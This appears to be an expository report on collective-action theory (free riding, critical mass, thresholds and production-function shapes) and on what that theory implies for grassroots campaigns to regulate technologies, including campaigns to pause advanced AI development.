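# Critical mass and self-sustaining collective action in campaigns for technology regulation

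## Regulation as a collective good, and what critical mass means

Campaigns to regulate a technology or pause its development nearly always start with a handful of people. Some then grow quickly, like the American campaign of the early 1980s to freeze the building of nuclear weapons and the European opposition to genetically modified crops. Others remain the work of their founders for years. Since 2023, several groups have campaigned for a pause in the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Sociologists and economists study such efforts as collective action, in which people pursue a benefit they will share. They often use the idea of critical mass to explain why participation sometimes grows suddenly. The term comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of radioactive material needed for a fission explosion.

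### Olson's argument

A collective good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from members of a group who did not help to produce it. Laws are collective goods. When a parliament bans a pesticide, the ban covers the neighbour who never signed a petition as fully as the person who spent every weekend on the campaign, and the same holds for a pause on developing a technology. The neighbour can therefore free ride, enjoying the good while leaving others to produce it. Laws also have high jointness of supply, which means that winning one takes about the same amount of work, time and money however many people benefit.

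In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group will not necessarily act together to further a common interest, even if they all want the same law and agree on how to get it. Most social scientists of the early 1960s had assumed that they would.

Suppose, for example, that a law would be worth $100 to each of a million people, and that a campaign with $10 million to spend would be certain to win it. If everybody gave $10, everybody would come out $90 ahead. But each person decides alone whether to give. If every dollar adds equally to the chance of success, one person's $10 raises that chance by one in a million, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. She keeps her $10, the other 999,999 people keep theirs for the same reason, and the law doesn't pass.

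Olson argued that even if she expects the others to stay out when she does, she has no reason to pay, because nobody in a very large organisation would notice one member's missing dues. He compared this to a competitive market, where every producer would gain if all of them cut output and the price rose. No producer cuts back to set an example, because in a large market nobody would notice. He also pointed out that governments still have to tax, even though they can draw on patriotism, a shared culture and everybody's need for law and order.

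Group size matters in Olson's account because it affects how much of the gain each member gets and whether anyone notices a member who stays out. He sorted groups accordingly, calling a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. That happens when the member's share of the group's total gain is larger than the cost divided by that total. Suppose the manufacturers whom a law would restrict stand to lose $20 million between them, and blocking it would cost $10 million. The ratio of cost to total gain is 0.5. If one firm carries $12 million of the loss, its share is 0.6, and it comes out ahead even if it pays for all the lobbying.

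If five firms instead have $4 million each at stake, each firm's share is 0.2 and none will pay alone. But each would notice if another dropped out, and they can bargain. They form an intermediate group, which may or may not obtain its good. The million supporters of the law form a latent group, because each holds a millionth of the gain, far below the ratio of 0.1, and nobody can tell who is missing. Together they have five times as much at stake as the manufacturers, but on this theory the manufacturers are more likely to organise.

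Organising also takes effort and money, some of it spent before the group has obtained anything, because somebody has to find the members, bargain over who pays and run an office. In *collective action*, an entry for a dictionary of economics, Olson (2008) lists consumers, taxpayers, the unemployed and the poor among the groups that fit the prediction. The 1965 book adds the multitudes who want peace.

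Some large groups do organise, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that individuals receive according to whether they contribute. Trade unions made membership a condition of having a job. The American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, had affiliated insurance companies and cooperatives that generally kept their benefits for members. As these businesses spread, its membership rose from 163,000 in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947. Olson found almost no evidence that farmers joined because of its lobbying. The Bureau seems to have grown very rapidly at times when its policies were least popular.

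A campaign against a technology can seldom offer its members insurance, but it can offer company and esteem. Olson counted these as selective incentives, but he thought they worked mainly among people who know one another, so a large group could use them only if it was a federation of small ones. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (2001) recall that critics soon noticed that supplying selective incentives is itself a collective good, with the same temptation to leave the work to others.

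Someone who cares about strangers' gains as much as her own can have good reason to give to a campaign, even if her gift barely changes its chance of success. Olson disagreed, arguing that a rational altruist would no more work for an imperceptible improvement than try to hold back a flood with a pail. But in the invented example, a $10 gift that raises the law's chance of passing by one in a million is worth a hundredth of a cent to the giver and $100 to all million beneficiaries together, ten times what it cost.

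He did concede that the theory offers little insight into philanthropic lobbies. In a footnote, he added that a person who expects an almost infinite benefit, such as a utopia, might rationally work for a tiny share of it. People who believe that a technology could end human life see the stakes as similarly large. His argument is therefore weaker for the committed few who start campaigns than for the mildly interested majority.

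The majority is not always as passive as Olson expected, either. His book came out in the 1960s, during one of the great periods of social movements, an irony that Oliver and Marwell say everyone noticed. In experiments that Marwell ran in the following decade, high school students could pay into a fund that the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the whole group, including those who had paid nothing. The students paid in less than would have been best for the group, but far more than economic theory predicted. Graduate students in economics were the only set of subjects who behaved as Olson's theory implied.

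### Three meanings of critical mass

In Olson's account of large groups, each person decides without regard to what others have done. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) dropped that assumption in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*. In their model, people decide in turn, knowing how much others have already given, so one person's contribution can make the next person's more or less worthwhile. This gave critical mass a place in the theory of collective action. But writers on the subject use the term for three different things.

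Oliver and colleagues use "critical mass" to mean the small part of a population that makes big contributions while the majority do little or nothing. Sometimes these people provide the whole good themselves. A few willing complainants and the legal staff of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, won the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, which benefited millions who had done nothing towards it. At other times they make the early contributions that are needed before further ones have a noticeable effect, and many others then contribute.

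Other writers use "critical mass" to mean the number of participants needed to set off the rest. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must take part before that person will. People's thresholds differ, and Granovetter could calculate from their distribution how many would end up taking part. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of this literature, credits him and the game theorist Thomas Schelling with turning the idea into a general model, which Schelling applied to cases ranging from bank runs to pick-up volleyball games.

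In *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*, the sociologist Centola (2013) uses "critical mass" to mean the gap between zero cooperation and the level at which participation grows by itself. Such a gap can exist only if joining becomes worthwhile once enough others have joined. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each player does better by staying out however many others cooperate, so no group of volunteers of any size can start a chain reaction. Centola therefore treats mass action as an assurance game, in which a person stays out while participation is below her threshold and gladly helps once it is above. Mass action is hard to start because nobody gains by going first.

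In a hypothetical city, twelve people pay for an office and a year of organising, and a protest will keep growing without them once 300 people attend. Oliver and colleagues would call the twelve the critical mass. In the threshold tradition, the critical mass is 300. For Centola, it is the whole range from zero to 300 attendees, which the twelve have to get the protest through. Someone who reads that a critical mass can be very small may confuse these meanings and conclude that twelve marchers are enough to keep a protest growing.

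Specialists have not kept the meanings of "critical mass" distinct. Centola attributes his definition to Marwell and Oliver, among others, although Oliver and Marwell had objected twelve years earlier to readers who equated the critical mass with a threshold. They wrote that this reading applies only to the phase of a campaign in which early contributions make later ones more effective. When early contributions produce most of the benefit, the committed few provide the good, everyone else can free ride, and the early contributions need not draw in more contributors.

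For simplicity, this report uses a separate term for each idea. The critical mass is the small group whose large early contributions either supply the good or make it worthwhile for others to join. A threshold applies to a single person. The tipping point is the level of participation above which growth continues without further outside effort. The start-up cost is what somebody must contribute before such growth can begin.

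### An argument in five premises

In these terms, the case for thinking that a campaign for regulation can grow by its own force runs as follows.

1. Many people have an interest in regulation.
2. Over a reachable range, added contributions raise the chance of regulation at an increasing rate.
3. Some people have enough interest and resources to pay the start-up cost, or can agree to share it.
4. Others see these contributions and join because of them.
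5. Enough of them stay once the first push ends.

Therefore the campaign can become self-sustaining: participation recruits and keeps enough people to persist after the initial funding, organisers or news shock are gone.

Olson would have accepted that people share an interest but denied that collective action follows from it. Oliver and Marwell agree with him that a rational person will not make a contribution that has no noticeable effect, but they deny that individual contributions in large groups generally have no such effect. They think this depends on the production function, the curve that relates total contributions to the chance of obtaining the good. According to Premise 2, this curve bends upwards, so a person who finds the fund half full has more reason to give than one who finds it empty.

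People who have more reason to contribute may still not have enough. If the curve in the invented example became ten times steeper, a $10 gift would be worth a tenth of a cent to the giver instead of a hundredth. So for a law whose benefits are spread over a million people, the interest in premise 1 has to include more than private gain. Concern for others or the company of fellow campaigners could provide the additional motive.

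An upward-bending curve also starts out flat, which is why the argument needs premise 3. The first contributions achieve almost nothing, so the campaign never gets under way unless somebody makes them anyway. Oliver and colleagues observe that free riding is hardly the problem in that case: "nobody rides free because nobody contributes and there is no ride."

Premise 4 holds automatically in their model, because they assume that everyone knows exactly how much everyone else has given. Campaigners cannot assume this. Someone who might have joined after learning that 300 people had gathered in a square will stay at home if she never hears of them, or if she thinks they are already enough.

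Premise 5 has no counterpart in the model. Oliver and colleagues describe a single collective action in which contributions add up and nobody withdraws one. But a campaign for a law may need people for years, and they can leave at any time.

The conclusion is about participation, not about winning regulation. The court victory in the school segregation case did not depend on a crowd. The Farm Bureau had a large, stable membership that owed little to its record in the legislature. A protest movement could likewise keep its marchers for a decade without getting a law, or get one in its first year and dissolve. According to premise 2, the chance of regulation rises at an increasing rate over some range, but it could still be small.

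## How contributions turn into a chance of regulation

Premise 2 concerns the shape of a curve, and Oliver and colleagues worked out what follows from different shapes. Their main example is a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose owners learn that the city plans to close the local school. Closure would cost them $20 million in property values, or an average of $20,000 a home. The school will close if they raise nothing, but with $100,000 they can hire a lawyer who will certainly win in court. A sum in between buys some chance of winning. The open school is a collective good because it protects the price of every house.

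The owners decide in turn. Each knows how much another dollar would raise the chance of success, and she gives if she expects to come out ahead.

### One owner and three curves

One of the owners is a developer with 50 unsold houses, who stands to lose $1 million. Let V be what the open school is worth to an owner, r the number of dollars she contributes, P(r) the chance of success that those dollars buy, and k the cost of contributing one dollar, which is simply $1. If nobody else has given anything, her net payoff N is

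N(r) = VP(r) − kr

Another dollar is worth giving as long as it raises the chance of success by more than k/V, which is one in a million for the developer. When the slope of the curve, P′(r), equals k/V, the expected benefit to him of another dollar equals its cost.

Suppose first that the production function decelerates, so that each dollar adds less than the one before. One simple example is P(r) = 2x − x², where x is the share of the $100,000 that the fund has reached. At $95,000, another dollar raises the chance of keeping the school by only one in a million, and the developer should stop there. The chance is already 99.75%, and the last $5,000 would add another quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $2,500 to him.

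If the curve instead accelerates, following P(r) = x², the slope reaches one in a million per dollar at $5,000. Stopping there gives him his largest loss, because he has paid $5,000 for a chance worth $2,500. He breaks even at $10,000, and his net gain keeps growing with every dollar after that, so his best choice is to pay the full $100,000 and gain $900,000. The condition P′(r) = k/V therefore marks where his net gain is highest on a decelerating curve but lowest on an accelerating one.

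A linear curve has no turning point. Every dollar raises the chance of regulation by 1 in 100,000, so the developer gains from each one and should pay for everything. An owner with $20,000 at stake needs a dollar to raise the chance by at least 1 in 20,000, so she should give nothing, however much the fund already holds. The invented campaign for a law worth $100 to each of a million people also had a linear curve, so its supporters had no reason to watch what the others did.

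An accelerating curve only partly answers Olson, though. The chance of success can't rise by more than 1 in total, so it can't keep rising by one in 20,000 per dollar for more than $20,000. If all 1,000 owners have $20,000 at stake, and each counts only what her own gift does for her own house, together they will give the fund at most $20,000. By the same arithmetic, the million people who want the law would together give at most $100 towards the $10 million it needs. A large campaign therefore needs some further motive as well as an accelerating curve. That motive could be concern for others or the prospect that one's own gift will bring in more gifts.

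### When the first gifts do most of the work

Oliver and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate a decelerating production function, in which each contribution adds less than the one before. In a middle-class district, one telephone call to city hall about a pothole might make the chance of a repair 0.4. A second call raises it to 0.7 and a third to 0.8, but the sixth raises it only from 0.88 to 0.9. Oliver and colleagues apply the same idea to the school, where paying $10,000 to retain a lawyer might be enough to make the board back down nine times out of ten if it values the neighbourhood's support.

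Each of those dollars adds 0.00009 to the chance of success, so giving is worthwhile for anyone with more than $11,111 at stake. Oliver and colleagues assume that the owners' stakes are normally distributed, with a mean of $20,000 and a standard deviation of $27,000. About 630 of the 1,000 owners then have enough at stake to give. With $2,000 each to spare, they could give $1.26 million, far more than the $10,000 the lawyer needs. But the next $10,000 would only raise the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.92. An owner would need $500,000 at stake to find that worthwhile, and nobody has that much, so contributions stop at $10,000.

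Oliver and colleagues call the unused money a surplus. Each of the 630 owners would gain by giving if nobody else did, whereas in the situation Olson described, people lose by giving whatever others do. The owners hold back only because somebody else might pay, which gives them a reason to look less interested than they are. Game theorists call such contributions strategic substitutes, meaning that one person's gift makes another's less likely.

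Economists tend to predict that in this situation everybody waits and nobody contributes. Oliver and colleagues are less pessimistic, because a person with a lot to gain from a small contribution may not mind if it turns out to be unnecessary, as when several people report the same pothole. They also cite Oliver's earlier research on neighbourhood organisations, which found that active members were less likely than token members to believe that their neighbours would deal with a local problem. This is consistent with people stepping in when they think nobody else will.

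If the curve flattens more gently, the order in which people give can matter. Suppose that only six owners have money to spare: the developer, with $10,000, and five others, each with $2,000 and the usual $20,000 at stake. The first $10,000 given produces a 0.6 chance of regulation, and the next $10,000 adds 0.1. If the five give first, the developer still gains by adding his $10,000, because with $1 million at stake, the extra 0.1 is worth $100,000 to him. If the developer gives first, the five keep their money because together they would add only 0.1 to the chance, and the fund ends up with $10,000 instead of $20,000.

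People with the most at stake usually contribute first. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, this order reduced total contributions by as much as 20% to 30% compared with starting from the least interested. The researchers think fundraisers avoid the problem when a keen donor offers to match smaller gifts, because the donor then gives only after others have. The problem also arises with unpaid work. A parent who would gladly have taught astronomy to the Girl Scouts ends up calling the meetings and keeping the books, because the other parents are content for the troop merely to exist.

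### When the first gifts do almost nothing

The school board might instead care little about the neighbourhood and give way only when it is about to lose in court. The steep curve is then reversed, so that the last $10,000 adds 0.9 to the chance that the board gives way and the $10,000 before it adds 0.02. The first $80,000 adds only 0.08, or about 0.01 for every $10,000, so an owner who could give $10,000 would need roughly $1 million at stake to start the fund. There are still 630 owners willing to pay the last $10,000, but the fund never gets near the $90,000 it needs before they would give.

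Here contributions are strategic complements, meaning one person's gift makes another's more likely. Oliver and colleagues expect a homogeneous group in this position to produce "a lot of nothing going on", but they expect contributions to snowball if something gets them started. A rich donor could pay for everything, or people could each promise to give if all the others do.

Another pothole example illustrates this case. In a poor district with little influence, the first 20 calls raise the chance of a repair to 0.01, the next 20 raise it to 0.1, and another 20 worry officials enough to raise it to 0.9. The callers do the same thing as callers in the middle-class district, but the curve is different because officials respond to them differently.

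Economists usually assume an S-shaped production function, which accelerates first and decelerates later. In their book chapter *The dynamics of production functions*, Marwell and Oliver (1993) quote the sociologist Anthony Oberschall's reason for expecting this shape in street protest. He argued that a small demonstration has little impact, that extra people make a medium-sized one more visible, and that beyond a certain size they no longer make much difference.

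On an S-shaped curve, the slope equals k/V twice, once where the initial loss is largest and once at the best place to stop. If anyone contributes during the early flat stretch, it will be the people who care most. People who care less join while the curve is steep and stop when it flattens. By then the most committed have spent what they had, so contributions level off well below the maximum. On this account, a campaign can grow rapidly and still be unable to secure regulation.

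Oliver and colleagues also suspect that most contributions go to collective goods with decelerating curves, while most opportunities for collective action have large start-up costs and come to nothing. If so, anyone who studies only campaigns that took place will underestimate how often the curve starts flat.

### From curves to games

Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, connected the shape of the production function to the games that theorists use to describe cooperation. Suppose that two neighbours can each give $1,000 to a campaign to ban a pesticide, and that a ban would be worth $1,500 to each of them. If both give, the ban is certain, and if neither does, it is impossible. The shape of the production function determines the chance of a ban if only one gives. The table gives one neighbour's average gain or loss in dollars.

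| | Linear: one gift buys a 0.5 chance | Accelerating: one gift buys 0.2 | Decelerating: one gift buys 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Only she gives | −250 | −700 | 200 |
| Only her neighbour gives | 750 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Neither gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |

With the linear curve, she does better by keeping her money whatever her neighbour does. The same is true for him, so neither gives, and both end up with nothing when they could have had $500 each. With an accelerating curve, one gift alone is nearly useless. If her neighbour gives, she gets $300 by keeping her money and $500 by giving too, so she only needs to be confident that he will give.

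With a decelerating curve, one contribution produces most of the increase in the chance of regulation. Each of two potential contributors would rather give alone than see nothing happen, but would much rather the other gave. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The two contributors have to bargain over who gives. Heckathorn finds the same problem inside social movements, when purists accuse pragmatists of selling out and pragmatists reply that the purists will ruin everything.

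The value of the good matters as well as the curve. If the ban were worth $2,500 to each neighbour, both would give even on the linear curve, and they would form what Olson called a privileged group. If it were worth less than $1,000, both would be better off if neither gave, but two altruists might each give for the other's sake and regret it. Heckathorn calls this the altruist's dilemma and illustrates it with some of his relatives, who decided the adults were spending too much on holiday presents for one another.

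Whether a campaign is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how many people have joined, so a growing campaign can pass through several of these games. Centola simulated 1,000 people who face an S-shaped curve that is steepest when half of them take part. At the start, each person faces a prisoner's dilemma because one contribution achieves too little to be worth it to the contributor. As participation rises, the curve steepens, and people who would have stayed out become willing to join whatever their partners do. Past the halfway mark, the curve flattens, the remaining people face a game of chicken, and some never join.

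### What students expect of a protest

The model depends on the curve people have in mind when they decide whether to act, but it doesn't show which curve that is. Robbins, Matsueda and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping the Production and Mobilization Functions of Collective Action*, tried to identify it with a factorial survey, in which researchers vary the details of an imaginary situation and ask people to judge each version. They asked 880 undergraduates about a hypothetical student protest. They used the answers to estimate a production function, which relates turnout to the protest's perceived effect, and a mobilisation function, which relates turnout to the students' own intention to take part.

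Both curves decelerated on average. The students didn't all agree, so the researchers also sorted them into classes with similar patterns of answers. Most classes had decelerating curves, and a minority had linear or roughly flat ones. The students' interest in the collective good and their attitudes to protest helped predict which class they were in.

This is limited evidence against premise 2. None of these classes thought that each protester would add more than the last, but the survey measures what people expect, and students may be wrong about what sways a university, let alone a parliament. It also can't detect a flat early stretch in the curve unless some of the imaginary protests are small enough to fall within it. The survey is better evidence about who would join, because people act on what they believe the curve to be, though students can say they would attend an imaginary protest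 without ever having to do so.

The students' intentions are also hard to reconcile with the model. On a decelerating curve, each additional participant should make the next one less willing, because she has less to add. But the mobilisation function in the survey kept rising with turnout, though more and more slowly. Perhaps the students cared more about whether the protest would succeed than about how much difference they would make. A related survey, *Under What Conditions are Students Willing to Protest*, supports this reading. Its respondents' intentions depended on the size of the grievance, rewards and punishments, and turnout, and much of the effect of these factors came from changes in how likely respondents thought the protest was to succeed.

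Emotion may also matter. *Affect, Efficacy, and Protest Intentions* (Robbins, Pfaff and Matsueda, 2025), which surveyed 880 students, found that the size of a protest was one of the factors that increased both anger and a sense of efficacy, the belief that acting can achieve something.

If people prefer to join protests that look likely to win, a campaign can grow even on a decelerating curve, so premise 2 is stronger than growth requires. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017) note in *Protests as Strategic Games* that the free-rider problem suggests protesters are substitutes, so turnout by some puts others off, whereas models of protest often assume they are complements, so turnout attracts more people. Field experiments can directly test which effect actual turnout has.

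### Agenda, passage and enforcement

For a law to take effect, campaigners have to get the issue onto the agenda, win a vote, and then see that officials enforce the result. The production function can therefore be steep at one stage but almost flat overall. Suppose a series of marches raises parliament's chance of taking up a bill from 10% to 90%. If one such bill in 20 passes, and officials enforce half of those that do, the chance of effective regulation rises only from 0.25% to 2.25%.

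The number of participants seems to matter most at the agenda stage. In an experiment with Belgian politicians, Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, found that the size of a protest and the unity of its message did most to change the politicians' opinions and their willingness to act. But they compared only two sizes, about 500 people and more than 5,000, according to Pacific Standard's *Political Protests Can Indeed Work*. That is enough to show that the effect grows between those sizes, but not whether it grows at a steady rate.

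Later evidence suggests that large protests get a specific kind of attention from politicians. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) presented 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels with imaginary protests about housing, randomly varying their size, their peacefulness and whether they made a concrete demand. Large protests mainly made the politicians more willing to raise the issue with party colleagues and to have the police manage the crowd. Peaceful protests did more, also making them more willing to meet the protesters and listen to them. Concrete demands had no advantage over abstract ones. Left-wing politicians were as likely to listen to people squatting in an empty house as to peaceful marchers, perhaps because they expected to find their own voters among the squatters.

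A campaign can get legislators' attention without winning their votes. King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, studied bills to give women the vote in the American states. Suffragists got legislators to take up the issue, but differences in their tactics and organisation mattered less once a bill came to a vote. The researchers argue that each stage of the legislative process has stricter rules and more serious consequences than the one before. Campaigners run out of resources, and legislators who supported a cause early on, when little depended on it, reconsider when their vote will count.

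Lobbyists, who work closer to the vote, don't seem to face a steep curve either. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, examined 538 energy policies before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. On her estimates, a group lobbying unopposed would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points. Because opposing groups partly cancelled each other out, lobbying changed the chance by only 0.05 points on average.

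By the condition P′(r) = k/V, a group breaks even at that price only if it has at least $250 million at stake ($3 million divided by 0.012). Major oil companies were well above that threshold, since Kang puts the total value of the policies to them at over $400 billion. She estimates average returns on lobbying of 137% to 152%. For a supporter with $100 at stake, the same increase in probability would be far too small to justify the spending. Kang warns that her figures leave out lobbying to keep proposals from reaching Congress, so lobbyists' influence on the agenda could be larger.

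The 1985 model has no opponents. To keep the analysis simple, Oliver and colleagues exclude any resident who would profit from the school's closure. In a fight over regulation, the companies facing restrictions can respond to a growing campaign by spending more, which would flatten the supporters' curve just where it was starting to climb.

The political scientist Strickland studied lobbying over the Equal Rights Amendment, a failed proposal to write equality between the sexes into the US constitution. Across 6,952 votes by state legislators, lobbying for and against the amendment was correlated only with Republicans' votes, and it probably did not change the outcome. Lobbyists appeared most often in the states they thought most likely to approve the amendment. They may have expected their effort to matter more there, but this makes their effect hard to measure, because those states may have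 been likely to approve it anyway.

None of these studies traces the curve from a campaign's first contribution to its last, so they cannot show whether it ever accelerates. They make premise 2 more believable for getting an issue noticed than for getting a law passed.

For enforcement, we can only argue from examples. Oliver and colleagues compare the lawsuit against segregated schools, which needed only a few people, with the Montgomery bus boycott, which depended on mass participation. If a law lets any citizen sue or complain, and officials are willing to act, the first few complaints should have most of the effect, as they do for the pothole in the middle-class district. If officials are unwilling, complaints may achieve almost nothing, like the 20 calls from the poor district. A movement that needed mass participation to win its law might therefore need only a small legal staff to defend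 it, or it might need mass participation again.

Even within one stage, different tasks can have different curves. Oliver and Marwell describe a 2001 study of protest coalitions by Jones and colleagues, who argue that the curve for protest accelerates, while the curves for leading a campaign and framing its message decelerate. A tenth strategist adds little to a committee of nine, but a march may go unnoticed until a thousand people join. If Jones and colleagues are right, a campaign can have all the strategists it can use and still have so few marchers that one more makes little difference.

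### Acting without knowing the curve

In the model, everyone knows the production function, but real campaigners hardly ever do. They can't rerun a campaign with half the turnout to see what would change. When a law passes, they can't easily tell whether the marches, the lobbying or a change of government was responsible.

This ignorance can change what people do. Suppose a minister has privately decided to act if a petition reaches 100,000 signatures by the end of the year. The true production function is a single step at the 100,000th signature. But if the signers think the deciding number is equally likely to be any number up to a million, each signature seems to add one in a million to the chance of success. They then act as if the production function were a straight line, where nobody's decision depends on anybody else's, so the mutual encouragement that would follow from premise 2 never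 begins. An organiser can try to start it by announcing a target, but the signers know she has an interest in saying that the target is close.

People may also decide whether to contribute without knowing the shape of the curve. In models by the sociologist Michael Macy, people repeat what worked out well for them and give up what did not. Oliver and Marwell report that such models often produce much the same results as models in which people calculate ahead. But if the curve starts with a long flat stretch, people who learn this way would see their efforts achieve nothing and would tend to stop, even if the steep part were just ahead.

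## Who makes up the critical mass: group size, unequal resources and social ties

A campaign whose production function starts flat needs somebody to pay the start-up cost. The 1,000 owners with $20,000 each at stake could not get far, because together they would give at most $20,000. An unequal group likewise gives at most its largest single stake. If one owner has $1 million to lose, the limit is $1 million, even if the average stake is $20,000. So premise 3 depends on a group's most unusual members and on whether they can find one another.

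### Group size and jointness of supply

Olson thought that large groups were less likely than small ones to obtain a collective good. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that he was right only about goods whose cost rises with the number of people who share them. In their example, members of a university department can buy computer terminals with their own research grants if they let everyone use them. One more terminal raises the buyer's chance of finding one free when she wants it by 0.1 in a department of ten, but by only 0.01 in a department of 100. If a terminal costs $500, she has to value full access at more than $5,000 to buy one in the small department, and at more than $50,000 in the large one.

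The terminals have no jointness of supply, but a law has a great deal. Cleaning up a river costs more when there are more polluters, but campaigning for a law that makes them clean it up doesn't cost more. Olson wrote in a footnote that most of the goods he studied had high jointness, but according to Oliver and Marwell, he never discussed how this would affect his claim about group size.

Suppose a second million people would also gain $100 each from the law in the invented example. The first million still have $100 each at stake, and the campaign still costs $10 million. But there are now twice as many people who might pay for it, and some of the newcomers may be richer or more committed than anyone in the original million.

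A short formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a proportion p of all people care enough, and have enough money, to pay for a campaign's first year alone, and that chance determines which groups they belong to. The chance that a given person is not one of them is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody in a group of n people is one of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the group has at least one is therefore

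1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, the probability that a group has at least one such person is about 0.10 for 10 members, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99996 for 1,000. The expected number of such people rises from 0.1 to 1 to 10.

When p is zero, the formula gives a larger group no advantage. If a campaign costs so much that no supporter would pay for it, adding more supporters of the same kind does not help. Oliver and Marwell accept that this is common. They see a real dilemma of collective action but attribute it to the cost of the good, not the number of people who share it.

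Research on protest gives their argument some support. They cite a study of the 1960s riots in Black neighbourhoods of American cities, which found that the size of the Black population was the best predictor of disorder. Another study found that the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations on college campuses. Marwell had suggested that this was because the same small proportion of students everywhere is ready to demonstrate, so large universities are more likely to reach the minimum number a demonstration needs. But because these studies counted events, they show only that large groups produce more protest in total, not whether a few exceptional people were behind it.

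A large group may also need fewer contributors than a small one. Oliver and Marwell imagine that the users of a computer system want a $125 program that everyone could use, and that the average user is willing to give $5. If every user would give exactly $5, it takes 25 of them to buy the program, however many users there are. If some would give more and others less, an organiser can ask the most generous first. The table shows the smallest number of people who could then pay for the program.

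| Number of users | Everyone would give $5 | Normal distribution | Skewed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

In the normally distributed group of 100, one user gives $8, six give $7, twelve give $6 and one more adds the last $3. A group of 10,000 has about 60 people willing to give $8 and two willing to give $9, so 16 contributors are enough. In the skewed distribution, most people would give less than the average and a few would give several times as much. The seven contributors in the largest group include one who gives $22. Oliver and Marwell state that both distributions have a standard deviation of $1, but the probabilities they list for the skewed one imply a figure above $2. Part of the difference between the last two columns therefore comes from the skewed distribution's wider spread.

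The example treats people's willingness to give as fixed, whatever their motives, and ignores the work of coordinating them. But it weakens another of Olson's arguments, that friendship and social pressure work better in groups of moderate size. The seven people who pay are a small group even if 10,000 benefit, so the effect of friendship and social pressure depends on whether those seven know and trust one another.

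### When inequality helps

Inequality of interest matters whatever the shape of the curve, because somebody has to find the first contribution worth making. Oliver and colleagues retell the story of an industrialist who stood to gain $15 million from a change in the tax rules, while other people stood to gain $150 million. To help bring it about, he was prepared to donate $27,000 to politicians' campaigns. His contribution was worthwhile if it raised the chance of the change by at least 0.18 percentage points, so he did not need to wait for the others to contribute.

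Inequality of resources matters most when the curve accelerates. Suppose the curve is again P(r) = x², where x is the share of the $100,000 that the school's defenders have raised. An owner who can give only $5,000 to an empty fund creates a 0.25% chance of success, so she needs a stake of more than $2 million to come out ahead. An owner who can give $50,000 creates a 25% chance and needs a stake of more than $200,000. The richer owner may therefore contribute even if he cares much less about the school. Oliver and colleagues often saw this in their simulations.

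His gift also changes the decision for everyone else. With $50,000 already in the fund, the next $5,000 raises the chance of success by 5.25 percentage points, so it is worth giving for anyone with at least about $95,000 at stake. Before his gift, that threshold was $2 million. An owner with $20,000 at stake would still contribute only if the curve were steeper.

On a decelerating curve, a group's total resources matter more than who has them. When Oliver and colleagues made resources more unequal without changing the average, contributions stayed the same on average but varied more from one simulated group to the next. But when they perfectly correlated resources with interest, so that the most interested people had the most resources, contributions were two to three times as high as in groups with equal resources.

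A campaign can't count on the people who care most about an issue also having the most resources. People with emphysema want clean air more than most people do, but they may have less energy and money to campaign for it. Oliver and Marwell expect the critical mass to come from members of an aggrieved population who are well educated or politically aware, have time to spare, or do not depend economically on the people they oppose.

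*Social Networks and Collective Action* (Marwell, Oliver and Prahl, 1988) explains that inequality helps collective action when supporters' average resources are too low for people to act, but hurts it when the average is already high enough. Suppose that a protest meeting takes three hours and the average supporter has two hours free. If free time becomes more unequal, some people will have the three hours, and those who lose free time could not have come anyway. If the average supporter has four hours free, the same change leaves some people with less than three and reduces attendance.

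A second effect works against groups whose members are unequal in several ways at once. If 10% of supporters have plenty of time, 10% care intensely, and the two are unrelated, only 1% both have the time and care intensely. Greater inequality of each kind raises the risk that the people with time are not the people who care.

These results also depend on what a campaign asks for. Oliver and Marwell note in their retrospective that their models let people give part of what they have. Other modellers require each contributor to give everything or nothing, and they often find that inequality of resources reduces contributions, because a rich person with a mild interest then gives nothing. The all-or-nothing assumption may fit a sect that wants recruits to hand over all their possessions, but most campaigns accept small contributions.

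The political scientist Susanne Lohmann questioned whether the most committed people are as important as this theory suggests. She studied the protests in the East German city of Leipzig, using data on their timing and size and on the opinions of protesters and the general population. Lohmann argued that protest accelerates when moderates join early. In her model, people protest to show others how widespread dissent is, and a crowd of known extremists is poor evidence of that. Oliver and Marwell reply that she used her model to interpret the data without directly testing the model, but they take the challenge seriously. The committed few may still organise a protest, even if it needs moderates to grow.

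### Organisers and their contacts

A group can contain a critical mass and still be unable to act, because its most willing members may not know one another. Oliver and Marwell give the example of a large city where ten residents would each give six months to a nuclear freeze campaign. Those ten would probably never meet if social ties were random, but ties tend to form among people with similar means, interests or locations. The very rich tend to know one another, people drawn to politics go to the same events, and residents in the path of a planned expressway live close together. Supporters of a law on a technology that everybody uses are not concentrated in one place like those residents, so they may depend more on somebody to bring them together.

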